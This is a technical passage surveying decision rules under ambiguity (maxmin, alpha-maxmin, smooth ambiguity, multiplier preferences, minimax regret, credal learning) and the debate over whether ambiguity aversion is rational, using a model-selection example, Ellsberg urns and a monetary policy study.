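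Gilboa and Schmeidler allow two readings of the set. It can be personal, like an ordinary Bayesian's single prior, or it can contain the possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case their rule becomes Wald's minimax criterion. A developer who takes the second reading bases the set on evidence and chooses full caution within it, judging each model by the worst distribution in the set.

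### The identification problem

Suppose the records are poor and condition 5 might make up anything from 10% to 50% of cases. Model A's expected loss, $1 + 10q$, then lies between 2 and 6, and B's is 4. One developer gives weight $a$ to a model's worst expected loss in this range and $1-a$ to its best. A's score is $6a + 2(1-a) = 2 + 4a$, so this developer is indifferent between A and B at $a = 0.5$. A second developer is fully cautious but considers only shares from 10% to 30%. A's worst expected loss is then 4, so this developer is also indifferent. Their indifference between A and B therefore doesn't show which developer is less cautious and which is more certain of condition 5's share.

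A further choice can sometimes settle the question. For example, model R reverses A, with a loss of 1 in condition 5 and 11 elsewhere, so its expected loss is $11 - 10q$. The first developer scores R at 8, halfway between 6 and 10, and the second scores it at 10, its worst expected loss. If they could have a certain loss of 9 instead, the first would keep R and the second would take the certain loss.

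For other pairs of developers no such choice exists. If the first raises $a$ to 0.75, still over the range from 10% to 50%, and the second is fully cautious over 20% to 40%, both score A at 5 and R at 9. They also agree on every other model that has equal losses in conditions 1 to 4, because both scores equal the expected loss at a share of 40% if the model does worse in condition 5 than in the others, or 20% if it does better. Hartmann (2021) describes it as a well-known feature of the rule that the same preferences can be represented in more than one way.

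The two developers can choose differently when the evidence changes. Suppose new records narrow the range to 20–32%, and both accept this. The first now scores A at $0.75 \times 4.2 + 0.25 \times 3 = 3.9$ and picks it. The second scores A at 4.2 and picks B. A developer who has recorded only the old set, 20–40%, doesn't have enough information to say how the set should change.

### Weighting the worst and the best

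The rule with weight $a$ is called *alpha-maxmin* because most authors write the weight as $\alpha$. For losses it is

$$a \, \max_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + (1-a) \, \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell].$$

At $a = 1$ the rule is maxmin expected utility, and at $a = 0$ the developer considers only the best case. Over the range from 10% to 50%, the developer picks A when $a$ is below 0.5 and B when it is above 0.5.

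An observer who wants to use the rule to describe someone must first find that person's set of distributions. Ghirardato and colleagues show how to do this, and they do not assume that the person is averse to uncertainty. They call $f$ *unambiguously preferred* to $g$ if the person prefers $f$ to $g$ and still does after both are mixed with any third act in any proportion. They prove that there is a unique closed, convex set of distributions for which $f$ is unambiguously preferred to $g$ exactly when its expected utility is at least as high as that of $g$ under every distribution in the set. If the set runs from 10% to 25%, A is unambiguously better than B, since A's expected loss is never above 3.5. If it runs from 10% to 50%, neither is unambiguously better.

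They then show that the person values each act somewhere between its worst and best expected utility over the set. The weight on the worst, $a(f)$, may differ between acts but is the same for acts that rank the distributions in the same order. A larger set means that the person perceives more ambiguity, and a higher weight means that they are more averse to it. Aversion can be compared this way only between people with the same set and the same utilities, and among them someone who follows the maxmin rule is the most averse possible.

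The method separates two quantities, but it defines them by behaviour, and the set it finds may not match what a person would say they believe. It assigns the two developers with identical scores a set from 20% to 40% and full caution, even though one started from a set of 10% to 50% and a weight of 0.75. In *The α-MEU model*, Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) prove a related limitation. With finitely many states, an alpha-maxmin preference with a constant weight satisfies the axioms that Ghirardato and colleagues gave for it only if the weight is 0 or 1. This result applies to the example, which has five conditions. They also show that the axioms can hold for other weights when the states form a continuum.

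Ghirardato and colleagues mention two further problems. Someone who is aware of ambiguity but ignores it looks as if they perceive none. The method also attributes every departure from the independence axiom to ambiguity, although people depart from it even when they know the probabilities. For example, a developer who is certain that condition 5 makes up 20% of cases, but scores models by CVaR at $\tau = 0.5$, would appear to think its share could be as high as 40%.

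### Beliefs about the probabilities

An observer who knows only the range from 10% to 50% cannot say whether 50% is a serious possibility or a remote one. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, add this information. In their model the person has a probability $\mu$ for each candidate distribution $P$, and a function $\phi$ that expresses their attitude to not knowing which is right. They rank acts by

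$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mu}\big[\phi\big(\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\big)\big].$$

If $\phi$ is a straight line, the two averages reduce to one and the person maximises ordinary expected utility. If $\phi$ is concave, they dislike options whose expected utility varies a lot between candidate distributions. For losses, a convex $\phi$ expresses the same aversion.

Suppose that the developer thinks the share of condition 5 is 10% with probability 3/4 and 50% with probability 1/4, so that it averages the nominal 20%. A's expected loss is 2 or 6, with an average of 3. A developer with a straight $\phi$ picks A. Now let $\phi(t) = e^{t/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means more aversion. Indifference between A and B requires

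$$\tfrac{3}{4} e^{2/\beta} + \tfrac{1}{4} e^{6/\beta} = e^{4/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $e^{4/\beta}$ and writing $x = e^{2/\beta}$ gives $x^2 - 4x + 3 = 0$. The solution $x = 1$ corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, so the threshold comes from $x = 3$, which gives $\beta = 2/\log 3 \approx 1.82$. The developer picks A if $\beta$ is above this value and B if it is below.

*Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Bariletto and Ho, 2024) turns this model into a training objective. Its $\mu$ comes from a Dirichlet process, a standard way to spread belief over all distributions, centred on a compromise between the data and a prior guess. The paper shows that, for an exponential $\phi$, training is equivalent to a game in which an adversary changes $\mu$ but incurs a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL distance from the original belief. In the example at $\beta =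 1.82$, the adversary swaps the two probabilities, putting 3/4 on the share of 50%. This raises A's expected loss from 3 to 5, and subtracting the penalty of 1 again gives a score of 4.

As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the penalty on changes vanishes and the rule approaches the maxmin rule. As more data arrive, $\mu$ concentrates around the true distribution, and Bariletto and Ho prove that the objective converges to $\phi$ of the true expected loss. Since $\phi$ is increasing, the objective then ranks models by expected loss alone. The caution disappears with the ambiguity, even though $\phi$ stays the same. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) provide axioms for the smooth model and study the special case in which the person believes that data could reveal the true distribution, as enough records would reveal the share of condition 5.

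Whether anyone can measure $\mu$ and $\phi$ separately is partly an empirical question. Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018), in *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity*, tried to do so with students who could win €16 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from a bag. The bag held either 7 orange and 3 blue balls or the reverse, depending on a draw from a black bag of 12 numbered balls. Each student had a brief private look into the black bag. The researchers estimated three numbers for each of 84 students: a belief about the draw from the black bag, an aversion to risk and an aversion to ambiguity. The beliefs differed widely but moved in the right direction when the researchers changed the black bag's contents.

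For the median student, ambiguity lowered the value of the ambiguous bets by 7% of their expected value, and risk lowered it by about 5%. Assuming that every student thought the two bags equally likely would have changed Cubitt and colleagues' estimate of the ambiguity effect by at least five percentage points for 31 of the 84 students. Guessing at people's beliefs can therefore lead to badly wrong estimates of their attitudes. Separating the two still relied on assumed formulas for $u$ and $\phi$, and on the students believing that only those two bags were possible.

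The economist Larry Epstein used Ellsberg-style thought experiments in 2010 to challenge the claim that the model separates belief from attitude. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply in the journal *Econometrica*, argues that the model handles those cases naturally and that they do not threaten the separation.

### A penalty in place of a boundary

A set has a sharp edge. A share of 30% may count in full and a share of 31% not at all, which seldom matches what anyone believes. *Variational preferences*, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini axiomatised in 2006, replace the edge with a cost $c(Q)$ for each distribution:

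$$\sup_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - c(Q) \right\}.$$

If the penalty is zero inside a set and infinite outside it, the rule reduces to maxmin again. According to Bariletto and colleagues, the axioms keep the preference for hedging but weaken independence further than Gilboa and Schmeidler did.

In *multiplier preferences*, developed by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, the adversary's penalty is $\lambda$ times the KL distance from the nominal distribution. This gives the same formula as the entropic risk measure, so A and B again tie at a $\lambda$ of about 9.6. At the tie, the adversary raises the share of condition 5 from 20% to about 41%. That brings A's expected loss to about 5.15, from which the penalty subtracts about 1.15. The tie came at a share of 30% with a KL ball, which limits how far the adversary can shift the distribution but subtracts nothing from the loss.

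Operations researchers use the same idea under the name *soft robust optimisation*. The developer asks for a guarantee that weakens with distance, instead of one guarantee over one set. For example, they might require an expected loss of at most 4 when the share of condition 5 is no more than 25%, and a loss of at most 5 when it is no more than 40%. A meets both requirements, with worst expected losses of 3.5 and 5. If the developer required a loss of at most 4 for every share up to 40%, A would fail.

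Variational preferences give the developer more freedom than an uncertainty set does, but they do not separate evidence from caution. A low penalty on a distribution can mean that the developer finds it plausible or especially wants protection from it. Multiplier preferences represent the best estimate separately, as the nominal distribution, but combine doubt about that estimate and dislike of doubt in a single number, $\lambda$. In *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, Hansen and Miao (2018) formulate preferences that include both aversion to ambiguity about which model is right and concern that the models are misspecified.

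### Regret

Savage proposed a rule that needs no setting for caution at all. The *regret* of a model under a distribution is the difference between its expected loss and that of the best available model. *Minimax regret* selects the model whose greatest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{P \in C} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta)] - \min_{\theta'} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta')] \right\}.$$

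Over the range from 10% to 50%, A's greatest regret is 2, at 50%, where A loses 6 and B loses 4. B's greatest regret is also 2, at 10%, where B loses 4 and A loses 2. Minimising the greatest regret therefore leaves the developer indifferent, while the maxmin rule favours B. If the range stops at 40%, A's greatest regret falls to 1 and the developer picks A. The maxmin rule still favours B, because A's worst expected loss is 5 and B's is 4.

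The ranking depends on which other models are available. Suppose we add a model with a loss of 6 in every condition except condition 5, where its loss is 0. At a share of 50% its expected loss is 3, which raises A's greatest regret to 3, while B's stays at 2. The new model's greatest regret is 3.4, so nobody who follows the rule would choose it, but adding it breaks the tie in favour of B. This cannot happen under Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, because a person's preference between two acts does not depend on which others are available. In machine learning, training one more candidate network could change the ranking of the existing ones.

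### Why the parameters do not convert

All these rules can make a developer indifferent between A and B, at very different settings:

| Rule | View of condition 5's share | Setting for caution | Tie between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | From 10% up to a limit | The same limit | Limit of 30% |
| Alpha-maxmin | 10% to 50% | Weight $a$ | $a = 0.5$ |
| Smooth, exponential $\phi$ | 10% (probability 3/4) or 50% (probability 1/4) | $\beta$ | $\beta = 1.82$ |
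| Multiplier | Nominal 20% | $\lambda$ | $\lambda = 9.6$ |
| Minimax regret | 10% to 50% | None | At this range |

Cubitt and colleagues warn that comparing a parameter of the smooth model with the weight in alpha-maxmin is not meaningful. One reason is that the weight $a$ is a pure number, while $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are in units of loss. If the developer converts all losses from dollars to cents, the tie stays at $a = 0.5$, but the tie values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ become a hundred times larger.

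Even $\beta$ and $\lambda$, which share a unit, have different meanings. In the smooth model the adversary changes the probabilities of candidate distributions, under which A's expected loss is 2 or 6. In the multiplier model the adversary changes the probabilities of the conditions, where A's loss is 1 or 11. A developer who used $\beta = 1.82$ as $\lambda$ in the multiplier formula would score A at 8.1 instead of 4.

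Cubitt and colleagues recommend the *ambiguity premium* as a measure that does not depend on a particular model. It is how much less someone values an option than a person with the same beliefs and attitude to risk who does not mind ambiguity. For the smooth and multiplier developers at their ties, the premium on A is 1, the difference between their score of 4 and the neutral score of 3. The alpha-maxmin developer has no neutral score to compare with until they name a best estimate, because a range does not contain one.

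### Two settings in one learning system

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, apply a separation of this kind to neural networks. One setting, $\tau$, is the CVaR level and governs the attitude to bad outcomes under known probabilities. The other, $\alpha$, governs which probabilities count as plausible. (It is unrelated to the weight in alpha-maxmin.)

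For each new input $x$, the system compares the network's internal representation of $x$ with those of the training examples. It adds up the labels of similar examples, giving closer ones more weight, to get an estimate $\hat{p}$ of the label probabilities and a total amount of evidence $e(x)$. A distribution $p$ is plausible if it explains these nearby labels at least $\alpha$ times as well as $\hat{p}$ does, which is equivalent to

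$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{p}, p) \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e(x)}.$$

From this ball the system takes a lowest and highest probability for each label, and these limits define the uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}_x$, which the paper calls a credal set. The set is large when there are few similar training examples. The system then makes the prediction

$$\arg\min_{p} \; \sup_{q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} \; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q}\big[\max(\ell(p, Y) - v,\, 0)\big].$$

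Losses below the threshold $v$ do not count. The system sets $v$ on held-out data so that about a fraction $\tau$ of losses exceed it. Several familiar rules are special cases:

| $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | What the system minimises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Expected loss under the best estimate |
| Below 1 | 1 | CVaR under the best estimate |
| 1 | Below 1 | Worst expected loss over the plausible distributions |
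| Near 0 | Below 1 | Worst loss that any plausible distribution allows |
| Any | Near 0 | Worst loss of all |

Let $\bar{q}$ be the highest plausible share of condition 5. Model A's worst CVaR is $1 + 10\bar{q}/\tau$ as long as $\bar{q}$ is at most $\tau$, so it ties with model B when $\bar{q}/\tau = 0.3$. A developer who is sure the share is 20% and uses $\tau = 2/3$ is indifferent between the models, and so is one who allows up to 27% and uses $\tau = 0.9$. An outside observer still can't identify the two settings from the developer's choices, but the developer can revise $\bar{q}$ when the records improve without changing $\tau$.

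Löhr and colleagues tested the system on a simulated triage problem. Patients were healthy or had flu or sepsis, and the system could send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending a septic patient home incurred a loss of 20, and admitting a healthy one a loss of 8. Some septic patients belonged to an unusual subgroup, with only about 6 cases out of 120 in the training data. The system reduced the average loss in the worst cases (the CVaR) from 10.2 to 6.7 compared with an ordinary network that minimised expected loss, while the mean loss rose from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same decision rule to the network's single best estimate also reduced the loss in the worst cases, but with roughly three times the mean loss, because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care.

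The new system's advantage depended on how scarce the data were. With 30 cases from the subgroup instead of 6, the ordinary network's CVaR fell to 7.4. Applying the same rule to sets from an ensemble of ten networks gave 6.36, slightly better than the new system's 6.49. A method that trained directly on the worst losses worked with only a few cases from the subgroup, but failed as badly as the ordinary network with none.

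The driving task separates the two settings more clearly. A simulated car could take a short route through three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or a long safe detour. The short route had the higher expected reward, 20.4 against 14, but led to a crash about 27% of the time. The car planned from past data with between 1 and 50 observations of each hazardous cell.

A car that maximised expected reward crashed on about 27% of drives. When the data contained no crash, a car that minimised CVaR under its best estimates put the danger at zero and took the short route. The car with both settings never crashed. With $\alpha = 0.15$, a cell with no crash in one observation could still have a crash probability of up to 85%, and one with none in twenty could have up to 9%. On a larger map with rarer crashes, the car that relied on its best estimates became safe only after 167 observations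 of each hazardous cell, while the car with both settings was safe from the first.

These results show that a dislike of bad outcomes gives no protection from a danger that is missing from the data. The detour was not necessarily the right choice, because a developer who cared only about expected reward and knew the true crash probabilities would have taken the short route. The detour was also attractive only because the data covered it well, with 1,000 observations of each safe cell.

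The radius of the uncertainty set depends on both the evidence $e(x)$, which appears in the denominator, and the developer's choice of $\alpha$, which sets the numerator, $\log(1/\alpha)$. Löhr and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.95$ for triage and 0.15 for driving, so for the same evidence the driving radius is 37 times larger. When they varied $\alpha$ on medical images, values near 0 led to nearly uniform predictions, with good CVaR and poor mean loss. At $\alpha = 1$, mean loss was best on clean images, but losses rose sharply as the images became more corrupted. The paper therefore separates caution about risk from caution about ambiguity, but the size of the set still combines the evidence with the attitude to ambiguity.

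### One number for belief and caution

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, made the opposite choice for an idealised agent that learns from rewards. The agent assigns a probability to each of many *world-models*, which are hypotheses about how its environment works. At each step it adds world-models to a shortlist, from most to least probable, until the shortlist's total probability exceeds a number $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the smooth model). It then follows the policy with the best worst-case value over the shortlist.

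In the running example, suppose the agent gives probability 50% to a share of 10% for condition 5, 30% to a share of 20%, 15% to a share of 40% and 5% to a share of 60%. At $\beta = 0.75$ the shortlist contains the first two, A's worst expected loss is 3 and the agent picks A. At $\beta = 0.9$ the shortlist also includes the share of 40%, A's worst expected loss rises to 5 and the agent picks B. Raising $\beta$ changes the agent's choice, though its probabilities stay the same. Once a world-model is on the shortlist, its probability no longer matters, so the share of 40% counts as much as the share of 10%, even though the agent thinks the share of 10% is more than three times as likely.

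Cohen and Hutter can use a single number, $\beta$, because they aim to guarantee safety rather than represent anyone's preferences. They prove that, for suitable classes of world-models and events, designers can make it as likely as they wish that the agent will never cause an event that has not happened before, by setting $\beta$ high enough. The designers need not know which events to worry about, because past data cannot rule out a world-model in which some novel event is disastrous, and a long enough shortlist of world-models will include one.

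Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so it defers to a mentor, such as a human, when the value of the mentor's policy looks sufficiently higher than its own worst-case value. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. They assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, and the calculations are intractable in general. They also cite experiments from 2003 in which a more extreme rule, maximising the worst possible return, did more harm than good.

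## Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

A developer who prefers model B because the probabilities are uncertain gives up expected performance under their own best estimate. If this preference is a mistake, a worst-case objective is at best a convenient approximation, and the developer should settle on one set of probabilities and minimise the average loss. If it is a sensible response to poor evidence, the developer has a reason to want a worst-case objective for its own sake. Economists have argued about this since Ellsberg's 1961 paper, largely using a second urn example from that paper.

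### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a winning bet pays 100 dollars. You first choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins on black or yellow.

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Chance of winning |
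|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2/3 |

Many people choose red from the first pair and black-or-yellow from the second, the two bets with known odds. Someone who follows the maxmin rule and considers every mix possible makes the same choices, because each of these bets has a higher minimum chance of winning than its alternative.

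No single probability for black explains both choices, because it would have to be below 1/3 for the first and above 1/3 for the second. The choices also break the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility theory in 1954. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. The bets on red and black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Raising that payment to 100 dollars for both turns the first pair into the second, so someone who prefers red in the first pair should prefer red-or-yellow in the second.

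The principle is attractive because the choice makes no difference if the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, both pairs offer the same choice between red and black. Defenders of the common choices answer that the payment on yellow matters because it hedges a bet on black. Black and yellow balls always add up to 60, so a mix that is bad for a bet on black is equally good for a bet on yellow, and someone who holds both bets knows the odds of winning.

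### Losing money for certain

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Christopher Sims objected to economists who recommended maxmin rules to central banks. A rule can describe how people behave without being good advice, and Sims thought most policymakers would change their behaviour if shown its consequences. For example, a person who applies a maxmin rule separately to each choice can accept a *Dutch book*, a series of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

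Someone who judges each bet separately by its worst expected payoff can be led into a sure loss. Suppose one third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You hold a bet on black and a bet on red-or-yellow, which together pay exactly 100 dollars whichever ball is drawn. A dealer offers to exchange the bet on black for a bet on red, for a fee of 5 dollars. After the fee, your worst expected payoff from that bet rises from 0 to about 28 dollars, so you accept. The dealer then offers to exchange red-or-yellow for black-or-yellow, also for 5 dollars. The worst expected payoff rises from about 33 to about 62 dollars after the fee, so you accept again. Your two new bets also pay exactly 100 dollars between them, so you are 10 dollars worse off whichever ball is drawn.

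Developers could do the same with models. Suppose a company uses model A in one product and model R in another. A has a loss of 11 in condition 5 and 1 elsewhere, and R has the reverse, so their losses add up to 12 in every condition. The share of condition 5 could be anything from 10% to 50%. A's worst expected loss is 6, so the team using it switches to model B, which has a loss of 4 in every condition. R's worst expected loss is 10, so the team using it switches to a model with a loss of 9 in every condition. The total loss is now 13 in every condition, 1 more than before, because one team insured against a high share of condition 5 and the other against a low share, which cannot both occur.

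The usual reply is that the mistake is to judge the choices separately. Someone who considers both bets together sees that the dealer is offering 90 dollars for certain in place of 100, and refuses. More generally, a person who applies the maxmin rule once, over complete plans, never picks a plan that does worse than another available plan in every state. This argument defends well a developer who trains one model against one uncertainty set, but it doesn't help a company whose teams each choose their own worst case.

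### Plans that reverse

Even a person with a complete plan may want to abandon it after learning something. Suppose you have chosen black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. Someone draws the ball, tells you truthfully that it is not yellow, and lets you switch. If the urn holds $b$ black balls, the chance of red is now $30/(30+b)$ by Bayes' rule. This lies between 1/3 and 1, so the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. Under the maxmin rule, you now prefer red and would pay up to 33 dollars to switch from the bet you chose before the draw.

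Reversals like this are central to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's (2009) argument in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. A 2008 draft of their paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after hearing the problem explained without any added facts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only until people see what those choices lead to when information arrives.

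If you don't foresee the reversal, you can end up with a plainly inferior result. Suppose switching costs 5 dollars. You finish with 95 dollars if the ball is red, a loss of 5 if it is black, and 100 if it is yellow. Choosing red-or-yellow at the start would have given you 100, 0 and 100.

If you do foresee it, you may refuse free information. Suppose someone offers to tell you whether the ball is yellow before you choose. You know you would choose red if told "not yellow", so accepting the offer leaves you with the red-or-yellow bet, whose lowest chance of winning is 1/3. You can get a 2/3 chance by choosing now, so you would pay up to 33 dollars not to be told. A person who maximises expected utility never pays to avoid information in a problem like this, because they can always ignore it.

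You could also commit to the plan and carry it out. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) develops ways of updating beliefs that allow this. With the urn, after hearing "not yellow", you could keep only the mixes with at least 30 black balls. The chance of black is then at least 1/2, while the chance of red may be as low as 1/3, so you stay with black as planned. But in the first pair of bets, where yellow pays nothing, you planned to bet on red, and to carry that out you would have to keep only the mixes with at most 30 black balls. So you would draw different conclusions from the same announcement, depending on a prize you can no longer win.

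Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare sticking to an original plan to the sunk cost fallacy. Suppose you could pay a fee in advance to receive 100 dollars if the ball is yellow. If you then learn that it isn't yellow, you can't recover the fee or win the prize. Someone who sticks to the original plan would now bet on black if they had paid the fee and on red if they hadn't. Economics teachers try to persuade students not to let past costs affect their decisions in this way.

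Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that these results come from basic trade-offs and need not discredit the theories. In the urn example, a person can do any two of the following but not all three: make Ellsberg's choices, carry out every plan, and ignore prizes that are no longer available. Al-Najjar and Weinstein give up Ellsberg's choices, while a defender of ambiguity aversion gives up one of the other two. Hill (2020) argues that the standard treatments incorrectly formalise dynamic consistency (the requirement that people carry out their plans), and that a better formalisation removes the conflict.

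Much of this hardly matters if a developer trains a model once and never revises it, because no later choice can conflict with the first. It matters more if the system acts in several steps and learns between them.

### Rectangular sets

Some uncertainty sets never produce reversals. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, consider a person whose preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every point in time, whatever they have learned. They prove that these preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the set of distributions is *rectangular* and the person updates each distribution in it by Bayes' rule.

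A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of its members' views about the next step with its members' views about what follows. The worst case over the whole problem then equals a worst case taken one step at a time:

$$\min_{Q \in C} \mathbb{E}_Q[u] \;=\; \min_{m \in C_1} \mathbb{E}_m\!\left[\,\min_{Q \in C} \mathbb{E}_Q[u \mid \text{first step}]\right],$$

where $C$ is the set and $C_1$ contains its members' probabilities for the first step alone. Someone can therefore plan backwards from the end, and will still agree with the plan when they get there.

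The set for the urn is not rectangular. You first learn whether the ball is yellow, which has a probability $y$ between 0 and 2/3. If it isn't, it is red with a probability $r$ between 1/3 and 1. In the real urn, $y$ and $r$ depend on each other because the overall probability of red, $(1-y)\,r$, must equal 1/3. A rectangular set must contain every pair of values in these ranges, including $y = 0$ with $r = 1$, which describes an urn with 90 red balls, and $y = 2/3$ with $r = 1/3$, which describes an urn with 10.

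Over this larger set, the lowest chance of winning with red-or-yellow is still 1/3, but with black-or-yellow it falls from 2/3 to 0. You would choose red-or-yellow from the start and have no reason to switch later. This removes the reversal, but you no longer make Ellsberg's second choice, and you have to act as if you did not know how many balls are red. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that requiring dynamic consistency may be limiting, but point out that a theory without it must also explain how a person resolves the conflict between earlier and later preferences.

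Ambiguity aversion can greatly reduce performance in robust planning, where an agent moves through a series of states with uncertain transition probabilities. Planners usually assume rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the worst case separately in every state, even when those worst cases cannot all occur together. They assume it because they can then solve the problem one state at a time, and without it the calculation is intractable in general. Suppose a robot must cross ten sections of floor. It falls on a dry section with probability 1% and on a wet one with probability 10%, and the planner knows that at most one section is wet. The robot's worst chance of crossing is $0.9 \times 0.99^9$, or about 82%. With a rectangular set, the adversary can make every section wet, which lowers the chance to $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The planner might then send the robot on a long detour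 to avoid a situation the planner knows is impossible.

### Beliefs without evidence

The objections so far hold the maxmin rule to the standard of consistency in Savage's axioms. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) reply that consistency is only part of rationality. Anyone who satisfies all the axioms acts as if they had an exact probability for every event, even events they know nothing about.

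Their example is a talk entitled "Cydophines and Abordites". Before it starts, someone who has never met either word must give a probability that all cydophines are abordites. Treating true and false as equally likely gives 50%. But the cydophines might be a subclass of the abordites, or the reverse, or the two classes might be separate or overlap, and treating those four possibilities as equally likely gives 25%. Any number is consistent with Savage's axioms, and nothing supports one over another. The axioms also allow absurd beliefs. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless, and therefore never changes their mind whatever the evidence, can satisfy all of them.

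An arbitrary probability is harder to defend when lives depend on it. Gilboa and colleagues describe an official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard programme for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but may cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows either probability. They argue that it would not be rational to make up probabilities and act on them. The official could instead keep to a default, such as existing medical practice, or choose the option with the least bad worst case. They admit that neither approach is perfect, since keeping to a default favours the status quo and choosing by the worst case violates the sure-thing principle. They conclude that some decisions may have no perfectly rational answer.

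This is a strong argument against the view that every well-informed person must have a single prior. It is a weaker argument for the maxmin rule, because a person who lacks evidence for a single probability often also lacks evidence for the boundaries of a set of probabilities. For example, an official who considers death rates of up to one in 100,000, but not one in 50,000, needs a reason for choosing that limit.

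Gilboa and colleagues also concede that Savage's axioms are more compelling when the possible states are a natural part of the problem and people can check afterwards which one occurred, as with the three-colour urn. In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, showing that the common choices break the sure-thing principle requires an artificial event, such as "black from the known urn and red from the unknown one, or the reverse". The bettor draws from only one urn and so never finds out whether this event happened.

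Models A and B are closer to the three-colour urn, since a developer can run both on the same scans and count how many come from condition 5. The axioms have less force when deploying a model changes the world, for instance when attackers adapt to it, because nobody then observes what would have happened with the other model.

### The least favourable prior

Sims would keep worst-case (maxmin) calculations as a quick way to construct a prior, which a decision-maker can then compare with what they actually believe. This works because a maxmin choice is often also the best choice under one particular distribution in the set.

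Suppose that the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ is convex and closed, and that the developer may choose between finitely many models at random. Then, under mild conditions,

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, z)] \;=\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, z)],$$

where $\theta$ now includes random choices. On the left, the developer chooses first and the adversary responds with the worst distribution. On the right, the adversary chooses first and the developer responds with the best model for that distribution. A distribution that solves the problem on the right is a *least favourable prior*. The developer's minimax choice minimises expected loss under it, so a person who simply believed this distribution could make the same choice with no aversion to ambiguity.

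In the earlier choice between A and B, the share $q$ of cases with condition 5 is between 10% and 50%. The developer's lowest achievable expected loss is A's $1 + 10q$ up to a share of 30%, and B's 4 above that. This loss is highest at every share from 30% to 50%, so all of those shares are least favourable. A developer who picks B acts as if they believe condition 5 makes up at least 30% of cases, and a colleague can check that belief against the hospitals' records.

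The result holds in general only if the developer can choose between models at random. Suppose the share could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, and the developer must choose A, its reverse R, or a third model whose loss is always 7. A and R both have a worst expected loss of 10, so the maxmin rule selects the third model. Yet at every share either A or R has an expected loss of at most 6, so no belief about the share can justify that choice. If the developer can toss a coin between A and R for each scan, the expected loss is 6 at every share. The coin toss is then the minimax choice, and a belief that the share is 50% justifies it. The same problem arises with neural networks because their loss is not convex in the parameters, so the network with the lowest worst-case loss may not be the best one for any distribution in the set.

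The least favourable prior also depends on the choice being made. In the urn example, a probability for black of 1/3 or less is least favourable for the first pair of bets, and 1/3 or more for the second. Only 1/3 fits both, and someone who believed that would be indifferent within each pair and would not pay the dealer's fees. Comparing the priors behind several decisions can therefore reveal a Dutch book before one accepts it.

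### A test on monetary policy

Kuester and Wieland (2008), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, calculated what a central bank would have given up by insuring against the worst case. When the euro began in 1999, the European Central Bank had no reliable models of the currency area as a whole. Over the next few years its researchers developed four, which disagreed about how interest rates affect inflation and output. They fitted these models to pre-1999 data that they had to combine from the member countries.

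The policy was a simple rule that set the interest rate from its previous value, inflation and the gap between actual and potential output. Its loss was a weighted sum of the variability of inflation, output and interest-rate changes. A rule tailored to one model could raise the loss in another by up to 360%, or make the economy in that model unstable. Kuester and Wieland therefore compared a Bayesian rule, which gave each model a probability of 25% and minimised the average loss, with a minimax rule, which minimised the loss in the worst model. They also calculated the probabilities that would have led a Bayesian to choose the minimax rule.

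| Weight on output in the loss | Rise in average loss | Fall in worst-case loss | Implied probability of the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 7% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 6% | 7% | 96.1% |

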